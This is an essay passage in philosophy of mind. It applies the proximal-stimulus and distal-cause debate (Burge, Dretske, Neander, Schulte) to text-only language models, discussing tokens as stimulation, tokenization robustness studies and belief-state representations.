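# Proximal stimulus and distal cause for a language model whose only input is text

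## Proximal stimulation, distal causes and constancy in perception

A person 1.8 m tall fills about 20 degrees of an observer's visual field from 5 m away and about 10 degrees from 10 m, yet looks the same height at both distances. Psychologists call this size constancy. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups it with related abilities under the name perceptual constancy. A white wall still looks white when the lighting changes, and a round plate still looks round when it is tilted and its image on the retina is an ellipse.

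Theories of perception describe such cases with two terms. Proximal stimulation is the physical or symbolic input that reaches a system directly, such as the light that falls on the retina. A distal cause is the thing or state further back in the causal chain that produced the stimulation, here the person standing down the road. Many philosophers and psychologists hold that perceiving begins when a system represents the distal thing as the same while the stimulation varies. They developed this view for animals with eyes and ears. It is much less clear whether a language model, a program that takes in and produces text, does anything similar, and the first difficulty is deciding what the two terms would refer to in its case.

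### Why the stimulation does not settle its cause

The 20 and 10 degrees come from school geometry. An object of height h at distance d, with the observer's eye level with its middle, takes up an angle of

θ = 2 × arctan(h / 2d)

so a height of 1.8 m gives 20.4 degrees at 5 m and 10.3 degrees at 10 m. In that direction the formula has one answer. In the other direction it has endlessly many. A child 0.9 m tall at 5 m also takes up 10.3 degrees, and so does an 18 m tree at 100 m, because in each case the height is 0.18 of the distance. The angle fixes that ratio and nothing more. To arrive at a height, the visual system needs an estimate of distance from somewhere else, such as the slight difference between the two eyes' images.

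This is a small instance of underdetermination, in which the same proximal stimulation is compatible with many distal causes. The philosopher Tyler Burge treats it as the central problem of perceptual psychology. In his lecture *Origins of Perception* (2010), which Barcellos (2026) translated into Portuguese as *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”*, Burge distinguishes two kinds of underdetermination. The stimulation does not determine what in the environment produced it, nor does it determine which perceptual state the system will form. On his account, regular processing patterns settle which state forms by favouring some possible causes over others. The perceiver neither knows nor applies these patterns, which describe how the system works. They usually lead to accurate perception in the environment where the animal lives.

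The visual system can also get the height wrong. If it treats a 1.8 m person at 10 m as standing at 5 m, the person will look 0.9 m tall. The retina has registered the angle correctly, so the mistake is about the person's height. Burge says illusions arise in this way, when an abnormal cause produces the stimulation that a normal cause usually produces. Such mistakes give content to the claim that vision is about the person and not about the light, because a state that was only about the light would not be mistaken here.

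In *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived*, Burge and Burge (2022) argue that people sense the retinal image without perceiving it. On the view they defend as the scientific consensus, people perceive distal properties, which include both properties that do not depend on the viewer, such as size, and relations to the viewer, such as distance and slant. They were criticizing a 2020 article by Morales, Bax and Firestone, who had asked subjects to tell an ellipse facing them from a circle. Subjects were slower when the circle was turned so that its outline matched the ellipse, and Morales, Bax and Firestone concluded that people perceive a "perspectival shape" alongside the real one. Burge and Burge reply that the turned circle also differed in shading and visible edges, and that weaker cues in the retinal image would explain both the slower responses and the drop in accuracy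 (94.6 against 98.5 per cent in the first experiment).

In their reply, Burge and Burge concede that the retinal image affects perception. A plate seen at a slant and the same plate seen head-on produce different perceptual states, though both represent a round plate. Constancy therefore does not require a system to discard information about how the stimulation arrived, which will matter for language models.

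### Burge's threshold

Burge's lecture defines perceptual constancies as capacities to represent a particular or an attribute systematically as the same despite significant variation in the registration of proximal stimulation. A particular is an individual thing, such as a specific person, and an attribute is a property such as height or colour. Burge uses the definition to distinguish perception from a more basic condition.

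Sensory registration, unlike perception, carries information about stimulation without representing anything beyond it. Information here requires only a statistical correlation, though some theorists add that the state must depend causally on what it correlates with, or that the correlation must serve a biological function. A plant's sensitivity to light meets all these conditions, and a water pump that responds to the level of liquid meets at least the causal one. Burge thinks the notion is useful in biology but objects to calling it representation. Describing a plant as getting the light level "right" adds nothing to an explanation that already mentions the correlation, the cause and the function. According to the summary of a talk he gave at Rutgers University's centre for cognitive science (RuCCS, *Some Remarks on Perceptual Constancies*, 2017), plants have registration, and science explains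 it differently from perception.

Representation in Burge's sense requires accuracy conditions that help explain how a system works. Vision science explains how the visual system comes to see a height correctly and when it gets the height wrong, so accuracy and error are part of its subject matter. Burge denies that biological function could supply such conditions, because survival is a practical matter and an animal could in principle do well with perceptions that were inaccurate throughout. For example, an over-sensitive predator alarm may keep an animal alive even though most of its warnings are false.

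This kind of explanation starts to be useful when a system has perceptual constancies. According to Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity*, Burge's 2010 book uses the term "objectification" for the step in which a system forms a state whose content concerns something beyond the proximal or subjective features of the individual. Burge holds that constancies are sufficient for objectification, but only conjectures that they are also necessary.

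Perceptual constancy is trivially sufficient for representation, as Burge says himself, because it is by definition a capacity to *represent* something as the same. So observing that a response stays the same while the input varies is not enough to establish representation. Every sensory system filters noise and tolerates some variation, since no two encounters with a thing stimulate it identically, and Burge counts none of this as perceptual constancy. He looks for processing organised around specific attributes of the environment, where the relevant variation depends on the attribute, such as distance for height or illumination for the lightness of a surface. Beyond that, he declines to give a general account of what separates perceptual constancy from other stable responses. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to apply the test to an unfamiliar system such as a language model,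 because there is no equivalent of the mature science of vision, which already uses the concepts of accuracy and error.

Burge's claim that perception requires constancies is an empirical conjecture about existing perceptual systems, although he is inclined to think it follows from what perception is. It has the odd result that tasting salt is not perception, because salt on the tongue correlates so directly with the sensation that no constancy is needed. Smell, too, seems to be largely registration. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, finds this hard to accept, and asks whether a sense of temperature could not misrepresent how hot a thing is even without constancies. If he is right, a system could fail Burge's test for constancies and still represent things.

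According to Burge, constancies require neither concepts nor knowledge, and he finds them in bees and spiders. They do require a difference between the thing represented and the way it is represented. Coliva reports that Burge compares them with the informative identities that interested the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star is the evening star" was informative to astronomers because the two names present one planet in two ways. On this comparison, seeing one height from 5 m and from 10 m is the perceptual counterpart. This suggests that a textual counterpart might be one thing presented under several names or descriptions.

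There is a further obstacle to applying Burge's account to a language model. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that Burge starts from sensory systems that already have suitable causal and functional connections to the environment, and explains only the step to objective representation. That starting point needs no defence for an eye, but it does for a program that reads text, because of the kind of input such a program receives.

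### What a text-only model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple numerical operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how such a model processes text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and passes each one to the model as a number. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. At this point the vector for "it" is the same wherever the word occurs.

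The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can take up information from "class". The pattern of activation at a given layer and token is an internal state of the model. The model's context is the sequence of tokens available to it when it computes its next output. In a conversation, this normally includes the earlier messages as well as the latest one.

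At the end of the stack the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the token "be" should score high. Software generates text by picking a token, adding it to the context and running the model again.

The weights come from training. During pretraining, the model processes a collection of text and code, often trillions of words, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Each correction compares the model's output with the next token in what somebody wrote, never with a cat or a street. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining turns it into an assistant, first with example prompts and responses, then with human rankings of its answers that favour helpful,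 honest and harmless ones.

Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a language model can deal only with tokens because it was trained to predict them. This reasoning leaves out posttraining, and it mistakes the training objective for a complete description of what the model does. A network may acquire many abilities because they help with prediction, and only studying the trained model can show which.

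One tool for that study is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's internal states. To test whether a model keeps track of grammatical number, for example, they feed it many sentences, record its internal states at one layer, and train the probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, those states contain information about number. Millière and Buckner stress that this evidence is only correlational, since the model might not use the information. Interventions can test whether it does. Millière and Buckner cite Lasri and colleagues (2022), who erased number information from a model's activations and found that the model got worse at subject–verb agreement.

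A successful probe shows only a correlation, so on its own it establishes only what Burge calls registration. Burge and Burge raise the same objection in neuroscience. They grant that distal properties become easier to decode from brain activity in the higher visual areas, but argue that activity that correlates well with a property need not be a perception of it. An intervention goes further and shows that the model uses a state, but it doesn't show what that state could be accurate or inaccurate about.

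The distinction is simpler to apply to models that take images, because the pixels clearly play the part of the retina and the photographed object that of the distal cause. Sun and colleagues could therefore borrow tasks from the psychology of vision to test 155 such models. Average accuracy was 72 per cent for shape constancy, 59 per cent for colour and 58 per cent for size. The average covers many small models, and the best performers named in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are old by now, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. Even for these models, Sun and colleagues leave open whether there is a real invariance to physical change or an imitation of one that comes from broad training data.

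A text-only model, one whose training data and inputs are text alone, has no such ready-made arrangement. Models of this kind are still available. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's R1, both released in 2025 for anyone to download, accept only text. Most leading systems of 2026 also accept images or use tools such as web search, so the text-only model is partly an idealised case. When a tool reads a thermometer and returns "21 °C", the model still receives tokens, but those tokens have a much shorter causal history than a sentence about the weather in a novel. Text-only models can still be capable. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, notes that the text-only version of GPT-4 and the version that accepted images scored about the same on most standardised exams.

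Whether text input counts as a sense depends on how we define a sense. Chalmers separates three strands: input from outside, sensory experience, and an analogue or picture-like form of representation. Text clearly supplies the first, but it is doubtful that a language model has either of the others. His working definition requires only one strand, so text input counts. But he chose that definition to be generous to his opponents, so it would be a mistake to rely on it to claim that language models perceive.

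Tokens are the natural candidate for a language model's proximal stimulation, since nothing else reaches the model. Identifying the distal cause involves a choice that vision does not present in the same form. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that text about cats causes a model's cat-related activations, and that cats have in turn caused the text. But cats cause text only through people who write about them, and in a conversation someone is also typing to the model, who may never have seen the cat. If the tokens are the proximal stimulation, is the distal cause the cat, the person who wrote about it, or the person typing? And does the model hold anything constant while the tokens change?

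## What makes a state represent the distant cause and not the near one

The cat, the writer and the person typing are all possible causes of one state. Philosophers of perception have argued since the 1980s over which of several possible causes a state represents, often using toads as their example.

When a worm crawls past a toad, a group of cells in the toad's midbrain called T5(2) becomes active, and the toad usually goes for the worm. We naturally say that the activity means something like "there's a worm". The worm reflects light, the light makes a worm-shaped pattern on the retina, and signals travel up the optic nerve to the cells. Each step in this chain causes the activity. The distality problem is the question of why a state represents a distant cause, such as the worm, and not a nearer cause in the same chain, such as the pattern on the retina.

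Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* (2019), separates the distality problem from the "vertical" problem. People who agree that the toad's state is about the thing crawling past can still disagree about whether the state represents it as a worm, as food, or as a small elongated object moving along its own length. Experiments help with the vertical problem. Balthazar explains in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that a piece of cardboard with the right shape and movement activates the cells, while food without that shape and movement does not. But the cardboard also makes a worm-shaped pattern on the retina, so this result doesn't help with the distality problem.

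### Why correlation favours the nearest cause

One simple proposal is that a state represents whatever it correlates with most strongly. Eliasmith and Usher have both developed theories of this kind with neuroscience in mind. On Usher's version, a state R represents S when two conditions hold for every rival cause S′ and every rival state R′:

P(R | S) > P(R | S′) and P(S | R) > P(S | R′)

The state R is more likely given the cause S than given any other cause, and S is more likely given R than given any other state. Neither probability has to be 1, so the theory allows for mistakes.

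Artiga and Sebastián object in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that such theories tend to pick the wrong cause as the thing a state represents. Their example is the fusiform face area, a brain region that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Its activity correlates with faces, but normally correlates better with earlier activity in the thalamus, which lies between the eye and the face area. The theory would therefore imply that the face area represents the thalamus.

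Each unreliable link in a causal chain weakens the correlation between a state and the causes before that link. Suppose a face produces a certain retinal pattern 95 per cent of the time, the pattern activates the face area 95 per cent of the time, and nothing else activates that area. Then the probability of activity is 0.95 given the pattern, but 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, given the face.

Eliasmith tries to avoid this by excluding causes that are related to the state by a computation inside the brain. Artiga and Sebastián reply that the exclusion does not cover light, which is outside the brain, and that it wrongly rules out states that represent other parts of the brain or body.

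Artiga and Sebastián also describe a case in which correlation gives the wrong answer about two equally distant causes. Drone flies are harmless but look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. If bees and drone flies trigger a predator's avoidance state equally often, Usher's first condition implies that the state does not represent bees. Yet it is hard to explain why a predator would pass up harmless food unless its state means "bee" or "dangerous animal". Artiga and Sebastián suggest that the state's function may have to determine what it represents, in which case correlation would play a much smaller role.

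Probes have the same problem, because an internal state that carries information about a cat may carry at least as much information about the words used to describe the cat.

### Dretske's answer: many routes and new ones

Teleosemantic theories explain content by biological function. A trait's function is usually defined as the effect that explains why natural selection favoured it. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* (Artiga 2021) gives the example of salivary glands, whose main function is to secrete saliva. Similarly, the toad's visual system may have the function of activating T5(2) cells in response to worms. Activating them in response to something else would then be a mistake.

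This leaves the distality problem unsolved. The toad's visual system responds to worms *by* responding to patterns on the retina. The philosopher Karen Neander accepts that a system selected for doing one thing by doing another was selected for doing both. It follows that the toad's visual system has the function of responding both to worms and to retinal patterns.

Fred Dretske ran into the same difficulty in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation". His example was a kind of ocean bacterium whose tiny internal magnets pull it towards magnetic north, which takes it down into sediment with little oxygen, where it can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria upwards to their death. They seem to be mistaken about where the oxygen-free sediment is, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, one can also say that the magnets' function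 is to indicate local magnetic north, which they did correctly. Dretske concluded that such a simple creature is not a clear case of misrepresentation.

His solution begins with creatures that can detect the same thing in more than one way. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, either of which produces the same internal state. The state can't be about the visual pattern in particular, because the sound also produces it, and it can't be about the sound for the same reason. Any choice other than the snake seems arbitrary.

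An opponent can still say that the state is about "this visual pattern or that sound", which philosophers call a disjunctive content because it joins alternatives with "or". Dretske responded by requiring learning. Suppose the rat learns that a certain smell goes with rattlesnakes, so that the smell now produces the state too. Later it may learn another sign. Because the list of stimuli keeps growing, the snake can be the state's content throughout the rat's life, but no finite list of stimuli can.

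The learning requirement is controversial. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning was meant to make misrepresentation possible but fails to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the requirement also seems to deny determinate content to innate perceptual systems, and that by 1988 Dretske appeared to have dropped it as a general requirement.

Garson defends a modified version, on which the mechanism's function is to produce the state in response to whatever stimuli learning recruits. The content is then never a particular list of stimuli, but it is less clear that the content is the snake, since "whatever stimuli learning recruits" still describes stimuli.

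### Neander's rule and the potassium insects

In Neander's own answer, published in 2013 and 2017, if one candidate content carries information about another and the reverse is not true, the second is preferred. A worm-shaped pattern on the retina carries information about the worm, but not vice versa, so Neander prefers the worm as the content. This answer does not depend on learning.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states the rule in terms of means and ends. A perceptual state represents a distant cause C, and not a nearer cause, under two conditions:

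- Natural selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to C.
- If selection also favoured it for responding to the nearer cause, this was because responding to the nearer cause was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

The toad easily passes this test because it responds to worms by responding to retinal patterns, and not the other way around.

The second condition always favours the more distant cause, so the first condition is supposed to keep the content from being too distant. For example, it excludes "food" as the content of a frog's visual state, because the frog's eyes are not causally sensitive to nutritional value. A frog will snap at anything small, dark and moving, whether or not it is nutritious.

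Schulte (2018) argues in *Perceiving the World Outside* that Neander's theory cannot account for distal content. In Schulte's thought experiment, as Garson reports it, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium and have evolved to snap at these insects only when the insects are red. The causal chain runs from the potassium to the red colour, then to the light, the toad's retina and its midbrain.

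Potassium passes the test that food failed, because it causes the colour that the toad sees. It also meets the second condition, because the toad's visual system responds to red as a means of responding to potassium, and the red carries information about the potassium. So Neander's rule implies that the toad's visual state means "there's a potassium-rich snack". But Neander holds that perceptual states represent surface properties such as shape and colour, and potassium inside an insect is not one. She must either change the rule or accept that toads can see hidden properties.

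### Schulte's three conditions

Schulte keeps the idea that a state's content depends on what the system has the function of responding to, but adds three conditions. First, a constancy mechanism must produce the state. In Schulte's example, an object 1 cm high takes up 2 degrees of the toad's visual field when it is far away and 32 degrees when it is very close. By the formula in the previous section, those angles correspond to distances of about 29 cm and 1.7 cm. The toad's T5(2) cells respond in both cases.

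Schulte then looks for the normal cause of the response, which is the type of cause that was at work when natural selection favoured the mechanism. The object was present every time, but the retinal pattern varied with the object's distance.

Under Schulte's second condition, a state's content is its "most natural (least disjunctive) normal cause". This rules out the disjunctive contents that troubled Dretske, such as "retinal pattern 1 or retinal pattern 2 or retinal pattern 3", and so on.

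Under the third condition, when several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate of them. This is where Schulte and Neander disagree about the potassium insects. Being red and being rich in potassium are both non-disjunctive, but being red is nearer to the toad in the causal chain, so on Schulte's theory the toad's state means "there's a red speck".

Schulte takes the emphasis on constancy partly from Burge, but uses it to support a teleosemantic theory. Burge rejects such theories and has complained that they count far too many things as representations. In *Perceptual representations*, Schulte (2015) had already argued that a teleosemantic theory can answer this complaint by borrowing some of Burge's own insights about perception.

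Balthazar imagines animals that could recognise a colour under many kinds of light, but whose ancestors only ever lived under one. Whenever the colour was present during their evolution, the same light reached the eye. The light was therefore as much a normal cause as the colour, and the animals' unused capacity for constancy does not separate the two. On this reading of Schulte, the stimulation must actually have varied while selection was shaping the system, a qualification that will matter when we look at trained systems.

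### Objections to Schulte

Garson first objects that Schulte restricts the conclusion of Dretske's argument without giving a reason. The argument is that when many stimuli lead to one state, it would be arbitrary to say the state is about any one of them. This reasoning applies equally to a rat that sees, hears and smells a snake and to an eye that corrects for distance. But constancy mechanisms, at least in the standard examples, operate within a single sense. Schulte could answer that he only wanted a theory of perception. Garson replies that, other things being equal, a more general theory is better.

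I don't think a narrower aim is much of a fault in a theory of perception.

 It does make a difference for text, though, because Dretske's broader version can be applied without first deciding whether a system has constancy mechanisms.

The second objection is that the naturalness condition is ad hoc. Garson agrees that contents should not be long disjunctions, but complains that Schulte stipulates this, whereas Dretske derives it from a fact about how some animals learn.

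Garson's third objection is that the choice between red and potassium is another case of the vertical problem, not the distality problem, because both are properties of the same insect. If that is right, the potassium case should also be a weaker objection to Neander's solution to the distality problem, although Garson still regards it as a serious challenge to her.

Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms fail and that Garson's Dretskean alternative has two fundamental problems, which Schulte calls the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions. Dretske's proposal is open to doubt on both points. Whether animals keep learning new signs in the way it requires is an empirical question, and a mechanism may not keep the same function as it comes to respond to new stimuli.

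Balthazar's objection is harder to answer because it concerns how constancy mechanisms work. In a simple example, a white surface reflects all the light that falls on it, and a grey surface next to it reflects half. A simple visual system treats the region that sends the most light to the eye as white and judges the other by comparison.

| Lighting | Light falling on white / grey | Light reaching the eye from white / grey | Surface that looks white |
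|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 / 6 | 6 / 3 | White |
| Dim and even | 3 / 3 | 3 / 1.5 | White |
| Uneven | 3 / 9 | 3 / 4.5 | Grey |

The system has colour constancy across the first two rows, and the third row is an illusion. But whenever the white surface correctly looked white, the light from it was also the brightest light reaching the eye. Being the brightest region therefore qualifies as a normal cause just as whiteness does, and Schulte's immediacy condition would favour it because it is a property of the proximal stimulation.

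Schulte's defenders might say that whiteness is a more natural property than being the brightest region, because being the brightest is a relation to other regions. Balthazar answers that a relation need not be disjunctive, and that surface colour often depends on relations too. For example, many materials absorb light only when its energy matches the gap between two energy levels of their electrons. One could instead identify colour with a surface's disposition to reflect light, but very different physical structures produce the same disposition, so colour may still be disjunctive.

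The two-surface system is deliberately crude, but Balthazar argues that more realistic models of colour constancy also work by extracting some feature from the stimulation. Any system that computes its state from the stimulation alone must respond to something its inputs have in common. The important distinction is between common features we can describe briefly and those we can describe only by listing the inputs.

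Neander's rule does better here, since responding to the brightest region is plausibly a means of responding to white surfaces. But her theory can select a cause that is too distant, such as the potassium inside an insect instead of the insect's colour, while Schulte's may select one that is too near, the light.

Ruth Millikan instead looks at how an animal uses the state. A frog's prey-catching system succeeds because there is food in front of the frog, so on her account the state represents the food rather than the retinal image. This explains the distant content without appealing to learning or constancy. But it makes the content "frog food", which brings back the hidden properties that Neander wanted to keep out of perception.

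### Four questions for text

None of these theories is generally accepted, and Neander's and Schulte's are only about perception. Neander's rule, for instance, was not meant to cover a thought about tomorrow, since tomorrow cannot have caused it. Still, the debate suggests four questions to ask about any proposed distal cause of text. If a state represents something, these questions help us choose between candidates for what it represents. They don't settle why it represents anything at all, which Artiga and Sebastián stress is a separate question.

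1. Do many different inputs lead to one state? If only one kind of input does, there is little reason to look beyond it. Balthazar's example suggests that we should also ask whether the inputs varied while the system was being shaped, and not only when someone tested it later.

2. Is the set of inputs open-ended? A fixed list invites the reply that the state is about the list. Dretske wanted an animal that keeps learning new signs of the same thing, which is more demanding than responding correctly to an unfamiliar input.

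3. Is the cause non-disjunctive? "A snake" is a better candidate than "a snake, a rope or a garden hose". If a proposed cause turns out to be a collection of unrelated things, a single cause that covers the same cases should replace it.

4. Is there a nearer cause that fits as well? This requires looking for features that different inputs share, as the brightest region was shared by scenes under different lighting. If such a feature exists, Schulte's theory favours it when it is as natural as the distant cause, while Neander's asks whether responding to it is a means of responding to something further away.

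## Tokens as the proximal stimulation of a language model

All four questions assume that we know what the proximal stimulation is. The case for tokens is that little else reaches a text-only model. As Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues point out in *A Blind Spot for Large Language Models*, ChatGPT doesn't receive the shapes of the letters when someone types "cat", because software has already turned the word into numbers. The sound of the word and a sarcastic tone of voice don't reach the model either. The model has to recover everything else from those numbers and what it learned in training.

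The electrical signals in the hardware and the letters of the text are rival candidates for the proximal stimulus. The signals are closer to the computation than the tokens are, but they vary between machines running the same model. The letters come one step before the tokens, which is too far from the computation, because the same letters can reach a model as different tokens, and its output may then differ.

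### How a sentence becomes numbers

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, give the example of "table", which a model may receive as one token or as two. "The table is old" could therefore arrive in either of these forms (the numbers are invented):

| Pieces | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| The / table / is / old | 11, 874, 32, 506 |
| The / ta / ble / is / old | 11, 95, 1730, 32, 506 |

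Both rows spell the same sentence, but 874 has nothing in common with 95 and 1730.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes byte-pair encoding, the usual way of choosing the pieces. The software starts with single bytes (one per letter in English), joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats this until it has a vocabulary. It then applies the same joins in the same order to any new text, so a given text always produces the same "canonical" sequence. Other token sequences can spell the same text. If every piece is in the vocabulary, a five-letter word, which can be cut in four places, has 2⁴ = 16 possible splits, and a 20-letter word has more than half a million.

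The canonical tokens often make no sense to a reader. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that the tokenizer for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

Models learn a good deal about spelling, but they learn it indirectly. When Zheng and colleagues asked a later Llama model to count how often a letter occurs in a word, it was right 66.5 per cent of the time with canonical tokens and 73.5 per cent of the time when each letter was its own token.

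### Tokens compared with light on the retina

Tokens are discrete and free of sensor noise, so a model can receive exactly the same sequence twice. It doesn't need the simple noise filtering that Burge refuses to count as constancy. But small changes in a text can change the tokens abruptly. Two retinal images taken a moment apart are usually similar, so a visual system gets some stability just by averaging, whereas averaging token numbers would be useless. If a model treats "Hawaii" and "hawaii" alike, it must have learned to do so in training, which makes this stability more interesting than tolerance of noise.

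Another difference is that tokens relate to their causes by convention. Geometry fixes the angle that a person fills in the visual field, but "cat" is connected to cats only because English speakers use it that way. The word still carries information about cats. In Usher's theory, for example, the probabilities are the same whether geometry or usage maintains the correlation. But to work out what a text is evidence of, we need facts about how people write rather than optics.

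The link between tokens and letters is also a convention, but a much simpler one. Each token sequence spells exactly one text, so the software can always turn the numbers back into letters. The underdetermination found in vision therefore doesn't exist between tokens and letters. It does exist between the letters and their meaning, and between the letters and what the writer meant to type, since someone who typed "form" may have meant "from".

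A model also can't move to change its stimulation. An animal that is unsure of an object's shape can walk around it, while a text-only model can at most output a question and wait for a reply. Burge's definition of constancy doesn't mention movement, so I don't put much weight on this difference.

Part of a language model's input is its own earlier output, and this is the difference that matters most for finding a distal cause. The number for "cat" is the same whether a user typed the word or the model produced it. People who hear their own voices also feel themselves speaking, but a text-only model has only the tokens, including any markers that show whose turn it is. When the input is the model's own output, the chain of causes leads back through the model before it reaches anyone else.

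### Text in training and text in the present context

Only the text in the present context is proximal stimulation in the sense used here. Training text changed the weights and is no longer there when the model answers. If the context contains "The table is in the kitchen", those tokens are acting on the model. If someone asks for the capital of France and the context doesn't mention Paris, the answer depends on text the model was trained on months or years ago. Training is closer to the evolution and learning that shaped the toad's visual system than to the light on its retina.

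This affects how we should interpret tests of stability. Balthazar's example suggested asking whether the stimulation varied while the system was being shaped. Training normally uses only canonical tokens, so "ta / ble" is a new stimulus for a word that appeared many times in training as "table". Misspellings are different because people make them constantly and many end up in training text.

### One word under many token sequences

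The nearest thing a model could represent beyond its tokens is the word. Zheng and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 20 benchmarks, changing how the text was split into tokens but not its letters. With random splits, Qwen kept 93.4 per cent of its normal performance, Llama 87.7 per cent and OLMo 73.1 per cent. With one token per letter, they kept 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 per cent.

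All three had been posttrained. Base models responded to letter-by-letter input with text such as "Yoou" and "haviin", although their answers were sometimes relevant to the question. Zheng and colleagues suggest that base models recognise the words but continue the apparent misspellings, while posttraining teaches a model to answer fluently however the question is written. In their tests, a base Llama model repeated oddly split words correctly 90.8 per cent of the time, and a posttrained one did so 92.0 per cent of the time.

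Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for representations of whole words inside Llama-2-7B. They split words that are normally single tokens into two to five pieces and recorded the model's internal state at the last piece. They then found the vocabulary entry whose input vector was most similar to that state. By layer 15 of 32, that entry was the original word more than 80 per cent of the time. When they introduced typing errors instead, the figure was about 40 per cent.

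Busigin and Pinter found that, in the same model, attention in an early layer carries a signal from the first piece of a split word to the last, and the next operation in that layer combines the signal with the last piece. They measured success by comparing the resulting state with the state for the unsplit word, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. "Po / or" scored 0.91, but "err / or" scored only 0.48. Moving the attention signal from successful runs into failed runs that ended in the same piece closed, on average, 53 per cent of the gap to the successful word. A version of this test adapted for comparison had about eight times as much effect on split words as on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the signal does more than mix neighbouring tokens. They found the same two stages in twelve models.

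These results are weaker outside English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) used random splits in 27 languages and six tasks. Performance fell by about 24 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 10 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. It fell more in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Further training on varied splits reduced the drop, and training on English alone helped in other languages too. This fits the idea that variation during training matters, but also shows that the ability isn't tied to the splits of particular words.

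Misspellings also remain a problem. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger models kept more of their accuracy as errors accumulated, but still lost some. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 models on simulated typing errors based on real keyboard layouts and found noticeable drops in performance among both small and large ones.

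This may be a small constancy, since different stimulation leads to similar internal states, and interventions show that the model uses the signals that produce them. But size constancy also involves telling a small object from a distant one. In a comparable test, Zheng and colleagues gave Llama models a correctly spelled word split into tokens in an unusual way and a misspelled word, and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2 per cent of the time and the posttrained model 55.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

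How damaging this is depends on whether the state is supposed to be about the string of letters or the word. If it is about the letters, the models fail to distinguish a change in the stimulation from a change in the thing itself. If it is about the word, they don't need to separate an odd split from a misspelling, because both are just unusual forms of input for the same word. I find the second reading more plausible, and it makes success with misspellings the better evidence, because recovering a word from a misspelling requires choosing between possible words, whereas recovering it from an odd split requires only joining the pieces.

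Even so, a match between two internal states shows stability, not accuracy. Busigin and Pinter compare one state of the model with another state of the same model, using the unsplit word as their standard. One of their cases looks more like a mistake. After "advance / d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The natural explanation is that the model got the word wrong, but this explanation concerns only written language. A model could identify every word correctly without representing the things words refer to, such as cats.

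### How a state can differ from its stimulus

Predicting tokens can also lead a model to track something that isn't given in any token. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) explain this with a source that repeats a cycle of three steps. It emits 0 at step Z, 1 at step O, and 0 or 1 with equal probability at step R. An observer sees only the digits and has to work out which step comes next.

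Suppose that the observer starts with no idea and sees a 0. Step Z always produces a 0 and step R does so half the time, so the 0 is twice as likely to have come from Z. The next step is therefore O with probability 2/3 and Z with probability 1/3. These probabilities are called the belief state, though the term doesn't imply that anyone believes anything. The general rule for updating them is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

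Here η is the list of probabilities before token x arrives, and T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of emitting x while moving from each step to each other step. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Applying the rule to a few short strings gives:

| Tokens so far | Next step is Z | Next step is O | Next step is R | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
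| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The strings 00 and 110 lead to the same belief state, while 00 and 10 lead to different belief states even though both end in 0. The strings 10 and 01 give the same odds for the next token but different odds for the token after that. This second token is certain to be 0 after 01 but has only a one in four chance of being 0 after 10. A good predictor has to distinguish 10 from 01, even though it is trained only to predict the next token.

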